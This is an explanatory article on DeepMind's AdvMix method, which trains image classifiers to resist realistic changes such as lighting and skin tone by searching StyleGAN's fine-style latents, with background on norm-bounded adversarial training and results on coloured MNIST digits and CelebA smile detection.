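# Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations (AdvMix): DeepMind's work on robustness to realistic image changes

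## Small pixel changes and DeepMind's 2019 call for broader specifications

Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations (AdvMix) is a method for training image classifiers to give the same answer when a picture changes in realistic but irrelevant ways, such as different lighting, make-up or skin tone. Gowal, Qin and five colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, proposed it in December 2019 in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*. Adversarial training, the standard way of making classifiers robust, had mostly dealt with pixel changes too small to notice, and they wanted to extend it to the larger changes that photographs undergo in practice.

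### Norm balls and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "sloth" along with a confidence. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training adjusts θ until the average loss over the training images is low. This procedure doesn't control how the classifier behaves on images that differ very slightly from the training examples, and classifiers turned out to be fragile on such images.

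DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) showed a photograph of a sloth beside a slightly altered copy. A network labelled the first a three-toed sloth and the second a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. The two images differ by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is two steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files usually use for colour.

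To study such failures, researchers needed a precise meaning for "small". They measure the change, δ, with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, and L0 counts how many values changed. All the images within a fixed distance ε of x form a norm ball around x, and a norm-bounded perturbation is any move that stays inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this to write attack and defence as one problem:

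$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change inside the ball that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimum is over the network's parameters, which are chosen as a defence to keep the loss low even on those worst images. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step, changing each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, the method moves back to the nearest allowed point before continuing. Training on the resulting images is called adversarial training.

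They tried it on CIFAR10, a benchmark of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step search for changes that would fool it. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unmodified images, so the method gave partial protection but lowered accuracy. A radius of 8/255 became a common setting, and DeepMind later compared AdvMix against both it and a radius of 4/255.

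### What a norm ball leaves out

The ball was always a stand-in for visual similarity, and Mądry and colleagues left fuller notions of similarity to future research. A small change in brightness shows how rough the stand-in is. A 64×64 colour image holds 12,288 values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to each (ignoring any already close to white) makes the picture slightly brighter without changing what it shows. The largest change is 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255, so training on that ball does not cover the brighter image.

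Widening the L2 ball enough to include the harmless brightening would also include images whose correct label has changed. The brighter copy lies about 11.1 away from the original in the L2 norm. Turning 41 pixels from black to white covers the same distance, and in a face picture of this size, 41 well-placed pixels are enough to redraw a mouth. Training the classifier to ignore such changes would be a mistake. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

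Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, gave another example: shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Many papers had justified small perturbations as a security concern, but when they looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep changes undetectable, they found no compelling example. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues proposed several other sets of rules for attackers, including the "content-preserving perturbation", which allows any change that preserves the content, so a picture of a particular person must clearly still be of that person.

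The gap also matters when nobody is attacking. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of their width or height. They tried 775 combinations per image and kept any that caused an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even random rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by up to 30%. Adversarial training on pixel changes did not carry over to rotations and shifts, and robustness to one was largely independent of robustness to the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift could still significantly change how state-of-the-art models represented about 40% of test images.

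### Bugs, specifications and the March 2019 post

The sloth comes from a post that DeepMind published on 28 March 2019. Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal, of the laboratory's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, wrote it using terms from software engineering. A bug, in that field, is any behaviour that departs from a system's specification, meaning what the system is supposed to do. The post defines a neural network's specification as a relation that has to hold between its inputs and outputs.

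Members of the group had already made this idea precise in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines a specification as a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and requires every input in the first set to produce an output in the second. Robustness in a norm ball is one example, where the inputs are the ball and the permitted outputs are those that score the true label above a rival label. Monotonicity is another, and requires that raising any input never lowers the output.

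The post set three tasks.

- **Testing** should search for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones, and the search has to be strong. Many image models that looked robust under weak attacks had dropped to essentially 0% accuracy under better ones. The group applied the same idea to agents that navigate mazes, and found that agents with human-level average performance failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes.
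- **Training** should produce models that satisfy the specification as well as fitting the data. Because any search can miss failures, the group also trained on guaranteed bounds: it enclosed all the allowed inputs in a box, pushed the box through the network layer by layer, and penalised the worst output that the final box contained.
- **Formal proof** should establish that no violation exists anywhere in the input set. The group's method computed an upper limit on the largest possible violation. It could fail to prove a property that was in fact true, but it could not prove a false one.

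The post closed with four hopes for the field, two of which bear on AdvMix. Kohli and colleagues said most work on adversarial examples had dealt with small perturbations, typically of images. They called this an excellent testbed, but wanted more work on other specifications directly relevant to the real world, which they had begun to study. They also said correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and hoped for systems that could start from a partial human specification and learn the rest from feedback.

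Kohli explained partial specifications in an interview that June, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019). He said that a set of labelled training examples is a specification, since it tells the machine what to do without telling it how. But it is never complete, so the developer has to find out whether the machine has learned what was intended or only memorised the examples. A few test questions are a poor check, because people's expectations about one another do not apply to a network. It can be highly accurate and still call a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the image. Kohli's team wanted to test a network on a whole "space of questions" at once. This requires a compact description of the space, much as six planes (the walls, floor and ceiling) enclose the infinitely many points in a room.

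This depends on defining the limits of the allowed changes mathematically. That is easy for a norm ball, where each pixel has a lower and an upper limit, but nobody has equations that describe how a given face could look in any plausible light.

The group's most ambitious attempt at richer specifications ran into exactly this. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the motion of a pendulum with friction. Such a pendulum can only lose energy. Its energy is

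$$E = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,l^2\omega^2$$

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height, l the length and ω the angular velocity. The specification is that the energy of the state the network predicts must never exceed the energy of the state it received. Qin and colleagues compared two networks. One had trained only to predict accurately; the other had also paid a penalty that promoted conservation of energy. At the larger perturbation size they tested, they could prove the specification around 64.16% of test points for the network with the penalty and 34.53% for the one without. The difference showed up in use. Over a simulated run of 200 steps, the first network's pendulum came to rest, as a real one would, while the second's kept swinging.

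This is a much richer requirement on the outputs than "the label must not change", but the range of inputs it covered had changed little. Qin and colleagues wrote that the property should ideally hold for all "reasonable" inputs. They found that set difficult to define in most applications, even for handwritten digits, so they settled for an L∞ ball around each test point.

### Generated images as a way out

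A generative model is another way to describe reasonable inputs. It is trained on many example images to turn a list of numbers, called latents, into new images. In a generative adversarial network, the type relevant here, one network (the generator) turns latents into images and a second is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The two are trained against each other, which improves both. Changing the latents of a good face generator produces a different face or a different photograph of the same face, whereas randomly changing raw pixels would produce noise.

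In a disentangled representation, separate parts of the latents control separate properties of the image. If one part sets the colours and lighting and another sets the expression, varying the first while holding the second fixed produces the same smile under many conditions. Such a change is called a semantic perturbation, and it can alter the pixels greatly without changing the label. Because the latents are numbers, a computer can search through them for such changes, as AdvMix does.

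Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) had already searched latents in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They trained a generator that takes a class as well as latents, then looked for latents that produced images a target classifier got wrong. One target was a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause an error. They generated a thousand images per digit that this classifier misclassified and asked five people to label each. By majority vote, 88.8% of the images showed the intended digit. The guarantee still held, because it covered only small changes to existing images and these images were generated from scratch.

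Removing the limit on pixel distance entirely creates a new difficulty, because an image that wasn't made from a labelled one has no known correct label. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle, and a defence would fail if it made a single confident mistake. Human judges had to approve every attack, which is workable for a contest but far too slow inside a training loop. Judges would not be needed if attacks changed only latents that don't affect the correct label.

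Generators were used less often to train classifiers than to attack them. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) searched for pairs of latents whose images were nearly identical but received different outputs, and trained the classifier to treat them alike. On MNIST, this raised accuracy under L2-bounded attack from the previous best of 91.88% to 96.26%. But the two images in each pair still had to be close in norm, so they could not differ by a change in lighting.

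Gowal and colleagues wrote that, apart from the work of Jalal and colleagues, little to no work had demonstrated robustness to large, plausible semantic changes, so the effect of training for it was unclear. They believed they were the first to compare searching for the worst such variant of each image with adding random variants to the training data.

Earlier work had partly filled this gap. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (May 2019) had already tested adversarial training against the attack of Song and colleagues and found it a quick and effective defence, though the purpose was to show that a better attack was needed. Engstrom and colleagues had compared worst-case with random training for rotations and shifts. They trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, and also tried a majority vote over transformed copies at test time. Their best ImageNet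 model reached 56% accuracy against the strongest search for harmful transformations, compared with 34% for a network trained on random transformations. Nobody had compared worst-case with random training for changes like make-up or skin tone, which have no formula and have to be generated by a model of the data.

The AdvMix paper cites neither DeepMind's post of nine months earlier nor the work on non-linear specifications, but it shares people and aims with the post. Kohli, Dvijotham and Gowal are authors of both, and the post names three more of the paper's seven authors, Chongli Qin, Po-Sen Huang and Timothy Mann, as group members or collaborators. AdvMix clearly fits the hope expressed in the post of moving past small perturbations. It fits the hope of learned specifications more loosely, because the generator learns from images what variation looks like, but a person still decides which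 part of the latents should not affect the label.

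## How AdvMix defines and searches for realistic changes

AdvMix keeps the structure of adversarial training but replaces the norm ball with a set of images that a generative model can produce. Gowal and colleagues defined this set for an ideal generator, then approximated it with StyleGAN, an existing face generator.

### Which latents affect the label

The ideal generator, written dec for "decoder", turns latents z into an image x. Its latents fall into two parts: z∥, which may affect the label, and z⊥, which does not. For a smile detector, z∥ would have to include the shape of the mouth, while z⊥ could hold the lighting. The formal assumption is a conditional independence:

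$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

Someone who knows z∥ therefore learns nothing more about the label from z⊥. Lighting may still predict smiling across a dataset. If people mostly use flash at parties, where they also smile, then brightly lit faces will often be smiling. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The assumption allows such patterns, as long as the lighting tells someone who already knows the shape of the mouth nothing more about whether the person is smiling.

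A semantic perturbation of an image keeps its z∥ and replaces its z⊥ with other allowed values. The set of all such changes is

$$\mathcal{T} = \{\, t \;:\; t(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, z_\perp)) = \mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp),\ \ \tilde z_\perp \in \mathcal{Z}_\perp \,\}$$

where 𝒵⊥ contains the allowed values. The semantic adversarial risk is the average, over examples, of the highest loss that any of these changes can cause:

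$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} L(\theta,\, t(x),\, y)\right]$$

Mądry and colleagues minimised this quantity with a norm ball in place of 𝒯. If a sufficiently flexible classifier reached the minimum, no change in 𝒯 would make it misclassify an image.

This is a specification in the sense used in DeepMind's earlier work. Its inputs are all these variants of an image, which the generator learned to produce from photographs, and the only permitted output is the original label.

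### StyleGAN's coarse and fine layers

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, described StyleGAN, which produces an image in two stages. First, a mapping network turns 512 random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into 512 new ones. Because the random numbers have a fixed distribution, a generator that used them directly would have to distort the relation between numbers and properties to avoid producing combinations missing from the training photographs, such as men with long hair. The new numbers can follow any distribution, so Karras and colleagues expected training to separate the properties better in them.

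The second stage builds the image through 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024. It always begins from the same learned 4×4 grid, so the latents act only through the layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values. StyleGAN adjusts each feature map h as follows:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; s\,\frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + b$$

μ(h) and σ(h) are the map's mean and standard deviation. The layer computes the scale s and shift b, together called its style, from the 512 numbers. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the previous layer's style, so each style mostly acts on one layer. This makes style mixing possible, in which the early layers receive one face's numbers and the later layers receive another's.

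Karras and colleagues also trained the network on mixed images, which made its mixed images more realistic. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. Images mixed from two sets of latents scored 8.22 without this training and 5.11 when 90% of training images were mixed. Unmixed images scored about 4.4 either way, so mixed images were still somewhat less realistic.

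The layers affect faces as follows:

| Resolution | Layers | Effect on a face | In AdvMix's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 to 8×8 | 1–4 | pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses | fixed |
| 16×16 to 32×32 | 5–8 | smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed | fixed |
| 64×64 to 1024×1024 | 9–18 | colour and lighting, fine texture | varied |

The experiments on faces vary only the fine style, so pose, face shape and glasses stay fixed. Gowal and colleagues say they vary the layers at resolutions from 128×128 to 1024×1024, but their code fixes only the first eight layers, so it also varies those at 64×64. They allow other choices of z⊥, provided the developer is certain that these do not affect the label.

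The classifier received each face shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Fine styles still matter at that size, because each one rescales entire feature maps and can change the colour of the whole image.

The generator's training data also limit the specification. Comments in the code refer to a StyleGAN trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Karras and colleagues, who collected the portraits, noted that the set inherits the site's biases. If the portraits never show a certain kind of lighting, AdvMix is unlikely to produce it.

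### Recovering the latents of a photograph

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a person, labelled "not smiling". AdvMix needs latents that reproduce this photograph, but StyleGAN has no component that computes them, so Gowal and colleagues found them by optimisation (Algorithm 1). The algorithm starts from the average latents and adjusts them over 2,000 steps until the generated image resembles the photograph. Each of the 18 layers gets its own 512 numbers, so there are 9,216 to adjust.

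Each step reduces a sum of three losses:

$$\|\hat x - x\|^2 \;+\; \sum_i \|A_i(\hat x) - A_i(x)\|^2 \;+\; 0.2 \sum_i \|A_i(x_{\mathrm{mix}}) - A_i(x)\|^2$$

The first term compares the pixels of the generated image x̂ with those of the photograph x. The second, a perceptual loss, compares the intermediate values A that the two images produce in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. These values reflect shapes and textures, so they help the optimisation when pixel differences alone are a poor guide.

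The last term is the mixing loss, which Gowal and colleagues added because many latents can produce the same image and not all of them mix well. With all 18 layers free to vary, the optimisation could use the fine layers to draw part of the mouth, and replacing those layers would then damage it. At each step the algorithm therefore replaces the fine latents with random ones, generates the mixed image, and penalises it if its VGG-16 features differ too much from the photograph's. This favours latents that keep the face recognisable under a new fine style. The whole procedure runs once per photograph, before classifier training begins.

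### Searching for a variant that fools the classifier

The search needs a limit on 𝒵⊥, because a normal distribution has none. A ball around the origin, where the probability density is highest, looks like the natural choice but would be a bad one in 512 dimensions. The squared length of a random z is a sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so the length is usually close to √512, or about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell, known as the typical set, and almost none lie near the origin. Gowal and colleagues defined the allowed values by this shell:

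$$\mathcal{Z}_\perp = \left\{\, \mathrm{map}(z)_\perp \;:\; \sqrt{d} - \delta d^{1/4} \le \|z\|_2 \le \sqrt{d} + \delta d^{1/4} \,\right\}$$

Here map is StyleGAN's first stage, d is 512, and δ is a small constant. Since d^{1/4} is about 4.8, the shell extends about 4.8δ on either side of 22.6.

Searching the whole shell would require computing gradients back through the mapping network, which they considered inefficient. Algorithm 2 instead searches near a few random points. For the "not smiling" face, it works like this:

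1. Draw 512 random numbers, pass them through the mapping network, and keep the result for the fine layers only.
2. Combine these fine latents with the face's own coarse latents, generate the image, and compute the classifier's loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to "not smiling".
3. Move every fine latent by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the loss. If this takes a latent more than 0.03 from its starting value, move it back to that limit.
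4. Take seven such steps, then start again from a new random draw, for five draws in total. Keep the image with the highest loss.

The classifier then trains on that image with the original label, "not smiling". To test a trained classifier, Gowal and colleagues used a stronger search of 10 draws with 20 steps each.

Gowal and colleagues demonstrated this search on five faces generated by StyleGAN. These faces didn't need Algorithm 1 because their latents were already available. An ordinarily trained classifier labelled all five "not smiling", and the search changed the label for four of them. Brighter skin and rosier cheeks tended to push the label towards "smiling". The researchers suggested that the altered images look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. If so, the search had found a spurious correlation that the classifier relied on.

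AdvMix still uses norm balls, but in latent space. The limit of 0.03 defines an L∞ ball centred on a random style, whereas ordinary adversarial training centres the ball on the original image. The final image can therefore differ greatly from the photograph, but most of the difference comes from the random draw. The gradient steps stay within a small box around the drawn style, and six steps of 0.005 are enough to reach its edge.

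The comparison method, RandMix, leaves out the search. It draws one random fine style and uses the result:

$$\tilde x = \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)_\parallel,\ \mathrm{map}(z)_\perp), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where enc stands for Algorithm 1. AdvMix thus differs from RandMix in two ways, since it picks the worst of several draws and also refines each draw with gradients. Gowal and colleagues did not test a version with five draws and no gradient steps, so their results cannot show how much each part contributes. Engstrom and colleagues had already gained a lot from taking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts without any gradients.

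### How it differs from mixup and Invariant Risk Minimization

AdvMix also resembles mixup, a popular way of creating extra training data. Mixup takes two labelled images and averages both the pixels and the labels, with a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a smiling face and a serious one into an image that looks like a double exposure, labeled "70% smiling". AdvMix instead combines z∥ from one image with z⊥ from another and keeps the first image's label. The result should look like an ordinary photograph.

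Gowal and colleagues illustrated the difference between AdvMix and mixup with 200 artificial points on a plane. The label sets a point's height, near 0 for one class and near 20 for the other. A latent unrelated to the label sets its horizontal position, near 0 or near 10. AdvMix produces new points in the same four clusters, while mixup also puts points in the empty space between them. They acknowledged that the comparison favours AdvMix, because it is given the true latents and mixup is not.

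Invariant Risk Minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses spurious correlations more directly. It requires training data sorted by environment, for example photographs from several hospitals or cameras, and looks for a predictor that works in all of them. Gowal and colleagues described its motivation as minimising the average loss in the worst environment:

$$\max_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_e}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

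where D_e is the data from environment e. AdvMix can be put in similar terms by treating each value of z⊥ as an environment and generating every training image in it. No one then has to collect or sort data by environment. The order of the maximum and the average also changes. Suppose one kind of lighting fools a classifier on half of all faces and another kind fools it on the other half. The error rate in the worst environment is 50%. But every face has some lighting that fools the classifier, so the semantic adversarial risk, counting errors, is 100%. AdvMix thus sets a stricter standard.

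### Does the fine style really leave the label alone?

If some fine latents do affect the label, AdvMix will tend to find them. For example, turning a serious face into a smiling one greatly raises the loss for "not smiling", and the classifier would then learn the wrong label for the new image. RandMix would produce such images only by chance. Song and colleagues had asked people to label their generated images, but Gowal and colleagues reported no such check and relied on examples and earlier findings about StyleGAN's layers.

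There are theoretical reasons for doubt. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot guarantee disentangled latents. Take two independent latents from a normal distribution, where a sets the colour of a face and b sets its smile. Now define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

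The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed. A generator that takes u and v and converts them back to the original latents will produce the same images equally often, but changing u alone will change both colour and smile. A method that uses only images cannot tell the two generators apart. The theorem proves that infinitely many such entangled versions exist for any set of two or more independent latents with a probability density.

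They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and identifying the well-disentangled models seemed to require labels. These models were variational autoencoders, a different type of generative model from StyleGAN, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about AdvMix.

The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and Locatello and colleagues pointed out that real data may have structure that a well-designed model can exploit. StyleGAN's design provides some structure, because its early layers work on coarse grids and its later layers add detail. A layer that works at 512×512 can easily change colours but can hardly change the angle of a head, which earlier layers have set. This makes the split plausible but doesn't prove it. Gowal and colleagues wrote that finding a suitable representation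 is "rarely possible", because people do not always know which variations should affect the label.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) searched StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, for single style values that each control one visible attribute. The value for smiling acts at 16×16, which AdvMix holds fixed. The values for hair colour act at 64×64 and the one for lipstick at 128×128, both of which AdvMix varies. These results independently support AdvMix's split between fixed and varied resolutions for a smile detector.

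They also found that the mapping network's outputs, the kind of latents AdvMix searches, usually affect several attributes at once. On a scale where 1 means that each number controls a single attribute, these latents scored 0.54, while the individual style values scored 0.63 or 0.75, depending on the test images. This matters less for AdvMix, because a single fine latent may change both hair colour and skin tone without harm, as long as the fine latents together leave the label unchanged.

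The same evidence shows that the split would be wrong for other labels. A classifier for blond hair or lipstick, both among the 40 attributes labelled in the CelebA face dataset used in the experiments, depends on features that the fine layers change. Gowal and colleagues tested smiling and three other attributes, whose names they withheld because of their "sensitive connotation". Readers therefore cannot check whether the fine style is irrelevant to those three, which weakens the evidence.

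Later theory has shown that a little extra information can replace full labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gave a framework for working out when such weak supervision is enough. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs of images that share some underlying properties, such as two nearby frames of a video. It proved that, if the properties are independent, knowing how many differ between the two images is enough to separate all the properties, even without knowing which ones differ.

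AdvMix needs less than this, because it only has to separate one group of latents from another. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that training on pairs of images with the same content but possibly different style can recover the content latents as a group, even when style depends on content. But someone must first supply pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the same face under two lamps. AdvMix was attractive partly because it avoided collecting such data.

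*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for pairs. Its method uses images sorted only by domain, such as male and female faces, and assumes that small changes in content and small changes in style alter the image in perpendicular directions. If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the method still recovers the content, but the learned style includes traces of it. AdvMix could still work in that case, because holding the learned content fixed would also hold the true content fixed. Timilsina and colleagues noted that StyleGAN2's training encourages perpendicular directions, but that nobody had established a guarantee for it. They also noted that lighting depends on the object it falls on. AdvMix draws the fine style independently of the face, so some of its combinations may not occur in real photographs.

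Varying pose would require a finer separation, because StyleGAN's coarse layers combine pose with properties that may matter to the label. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, showed that the usual training on pairs can recover the content as a group without separating its individual properties. Smith's solution is to vary each property by a different, recorded amount across copies of an image, so that each property can be identified by its pattern of variation. This worked almost perfectly on synthetic data and improved the separation on simple pictures of shapes, but the developer still had to know in advance which properties to vary.

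## What the experiments on coloured digits and faces showed

Gowal and colleagues tested AdvMix on handwritten digits, which they coloured to create a spurious correlation of known strength, and on unaltered photographs of celebrities. They compared it on both datasets with ordinary training, norm-bounded adversarial training, mixup and RandMix, which picks fine styles at random instead of searching for them.

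### Digits whose colour predicts the label

Gowal and colleagues coloured the greyscale digits of MNIST. They gave each of the ten digits its own mean colour and drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around that mean, with standard deviation σ. They chose the colours of the test images uniformly at random.

When σ is 0, each digit has its own colour in the training set, so a classifier can label all the training images from colour alone. On the test images, colour alone gives the right label only about one time in ten, so test accuracy shows how far a classifier learned to use shape instead. Raising σ makes the colours of different digits overlap, which weakens the correlation between colour and digit.

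The design resembles a harsher experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). That experiment has two classes and two colours, and randomly flips a quarter of the labels, so even a classifier that recognises every shape correctly reaches only 75% accuracy. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, but its correlation with the labels reverses at test time. In Gowal and colleagues' version, shape perfectly predicts the label, and colour's only advantage is probably that it is easier to learn.

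The DeepMind researchers trained a separate StyleGAN for each value of σ, using only the coloured training images, and treated the last resolution, 32×32, as the fine style. AdvMix and RandMix could then put the colour of a 7 on the shape of a 3, a combination that the training set never contains when σ is 0. The classifier was a five-layer convolutional network, trained for five passes over the data.

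RandMix and AdvMix beat the other methods at every σ from 0 to 0.4, and the gap shrank as the correlation weakened. With σ at 0, RandMix scored 99.11% and AdvMix 99.19%. Norm-bounded training with a radius of 0.1 did better than ordinary training and mixup, since a change of 0.1 per value can shift a colour slightly. Mixup did poorly because colour still predicts the label after blending. For example, a blend of a red 3 and a blue 7 has both a blended colour and a blended label.

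The success of both mixing methods is also some evidence for StyleGAN's separation of coarse and fine layers. Colour and shape varied together in the generator's training images, but its last layers could change colour without changing shape, at least for images this simple.

### Searching and sampling with a skewed generator

So far, AdvMix and RandMix had performed almost equally well. A generator trained on a balanced set of digits produces every colour often, so random draws are enough. To separate the two methods, Gowal and colleagues trained generators on mostly zeros, which made the colours of the other nine digits rare. RandMix's accuracy fell to 97.63% and AdvMix's to 98.79%. They thought the gap stayed small because all the colours contain some red, green and blue, so a network that has learned a few colours can also classify digits in the others.

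The researchers then removed that help by allowing only pure red, green and blue digits and replacing the network with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A red digit on a black background has zeros in its green and blue channels, so training on it doesn't change the green and blue weights. The classifier therefore has to learn the digit shapes separately in each colour.

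| Generator's training images | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

RandMix depends on how often the generator produces a variation, whereas AdvMix mainly needs its search to be able to reach it. AdvMix therefore offers some protection when the generator rarely produces a variation, but with balanced colours it scored about 3.5 points lower than RandMix (first row). Gowal and colleagues attributed this to adversarial training sometimes being unstable. Whether AdvMix is the better choice depends on how badly the generator under-represents the conditions that the classifier will meet.

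AdvMix probably held its accuracy in large part because its gradient steps moved red digits towards the other colours. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so five passes of RandMix produce 300,000 variants. If the generator reproduces the proportions in its training data, about 3,000 of these are green or blue at 99% red, and about 300 at 99.9% red. AdvMix makes five draws per image, and at 99.9% red the chance that at least one is not red is about 0.5%. The draws alone would therefore have given it green or blue digits about 1,500 times, half as many as RandMix had at 99% red, yet AdvMix scored higher. The role of the gradient steps is an inference from these totals, since Gowal and colleagues did not report which colours the search found.

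### Smile detection on CelebA

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities. According to *AFFACT* (2016), the standard split puts about 160,000 images in the training set and 19,962 in the test set, and no person appears in both. Gowal and colleagues trained the same small network for 20 passes on smiling and on each of the three unnamed attributes.

They measured clean accuracy on the unmodified test photographs. For accuracy under perturbation, they ran the stronger version of AdvMix's search on each test image and counted the image as wrong if any variant fooled the classifier. The results for smiling, from most to least robust, were:

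| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% |
| Norm-bounded, 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% |
| Norm-bounded, 8/255 | 89.29% | 56.19% |
| Mixup | 90.95% | 30.49% |
| RandMix | 90.36% | 23.51% |
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% |
| Cutout (hides random patches) | 90.44% | 17.55% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 90.88% | 15.46% |

The paper's abstract gives the headline result as a 21% cut in the smile detector's error rate. Ordinary training got 9.78% of the test images wrong and AdvMix 7.71%, and

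$$\frac{9.78 - 7.71}{9.78} \approx 0.21$$

On 19,962 images, that is about 410 fewer mistakes than the roughly 1,950 made by the ordinary classifier, which was one of the weakest in the table. AdvMix's error rate is also 15% lower than that of mixup (9.05%), which needs no generator, and 13% lower than that of norm-bounded training at 4/255 (8.89%).

The ordinary classifier was also weak compared with other smile detectors. *Registration-free Face-SSD* (2019) reported 92.81% for its own detector on CelebA, and 92.00% and 93.00% for two earlier ones. AdvMix brought a small network that used 64×64 images up to a level that other systems had reached without it. These experiments don't show whether a stronger classifier would gain as much. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) objected in particular to the lack of results on high-resolution images, which StyleGAN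 was built to produce.

On the other three attributes, AdvMix cut the error of ordinary training by 30%, 13% and 6%. The main paper compares AdvMix on the attributes only with ordinary training, norm-bounded training and RandMix, and AdvMix is the most accurate on all four. The supplement adds mixup, Cutout and CutMix. CutMix is slightly more accurate than AdvMix on attribute 3 (85.67% against 85.65%, a difference of about four images), an exception that Gowal and colleagues acknowledged. No other method did well as consistently as AdvMix. CutMix was less accurate than AdvMix on the other three attributes, and RandMix was less accurate than ordinary training on attribute 4 (76.41% against 78.05%).

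### Robustness from pixel changes

The differences are much larger in the second column of the table. For more than four fifths of the test faces, the ordinary smile detector either was wrong to begin with or became wrong with a fine style that the search found. AdvMix reduced this share to about a quarter.

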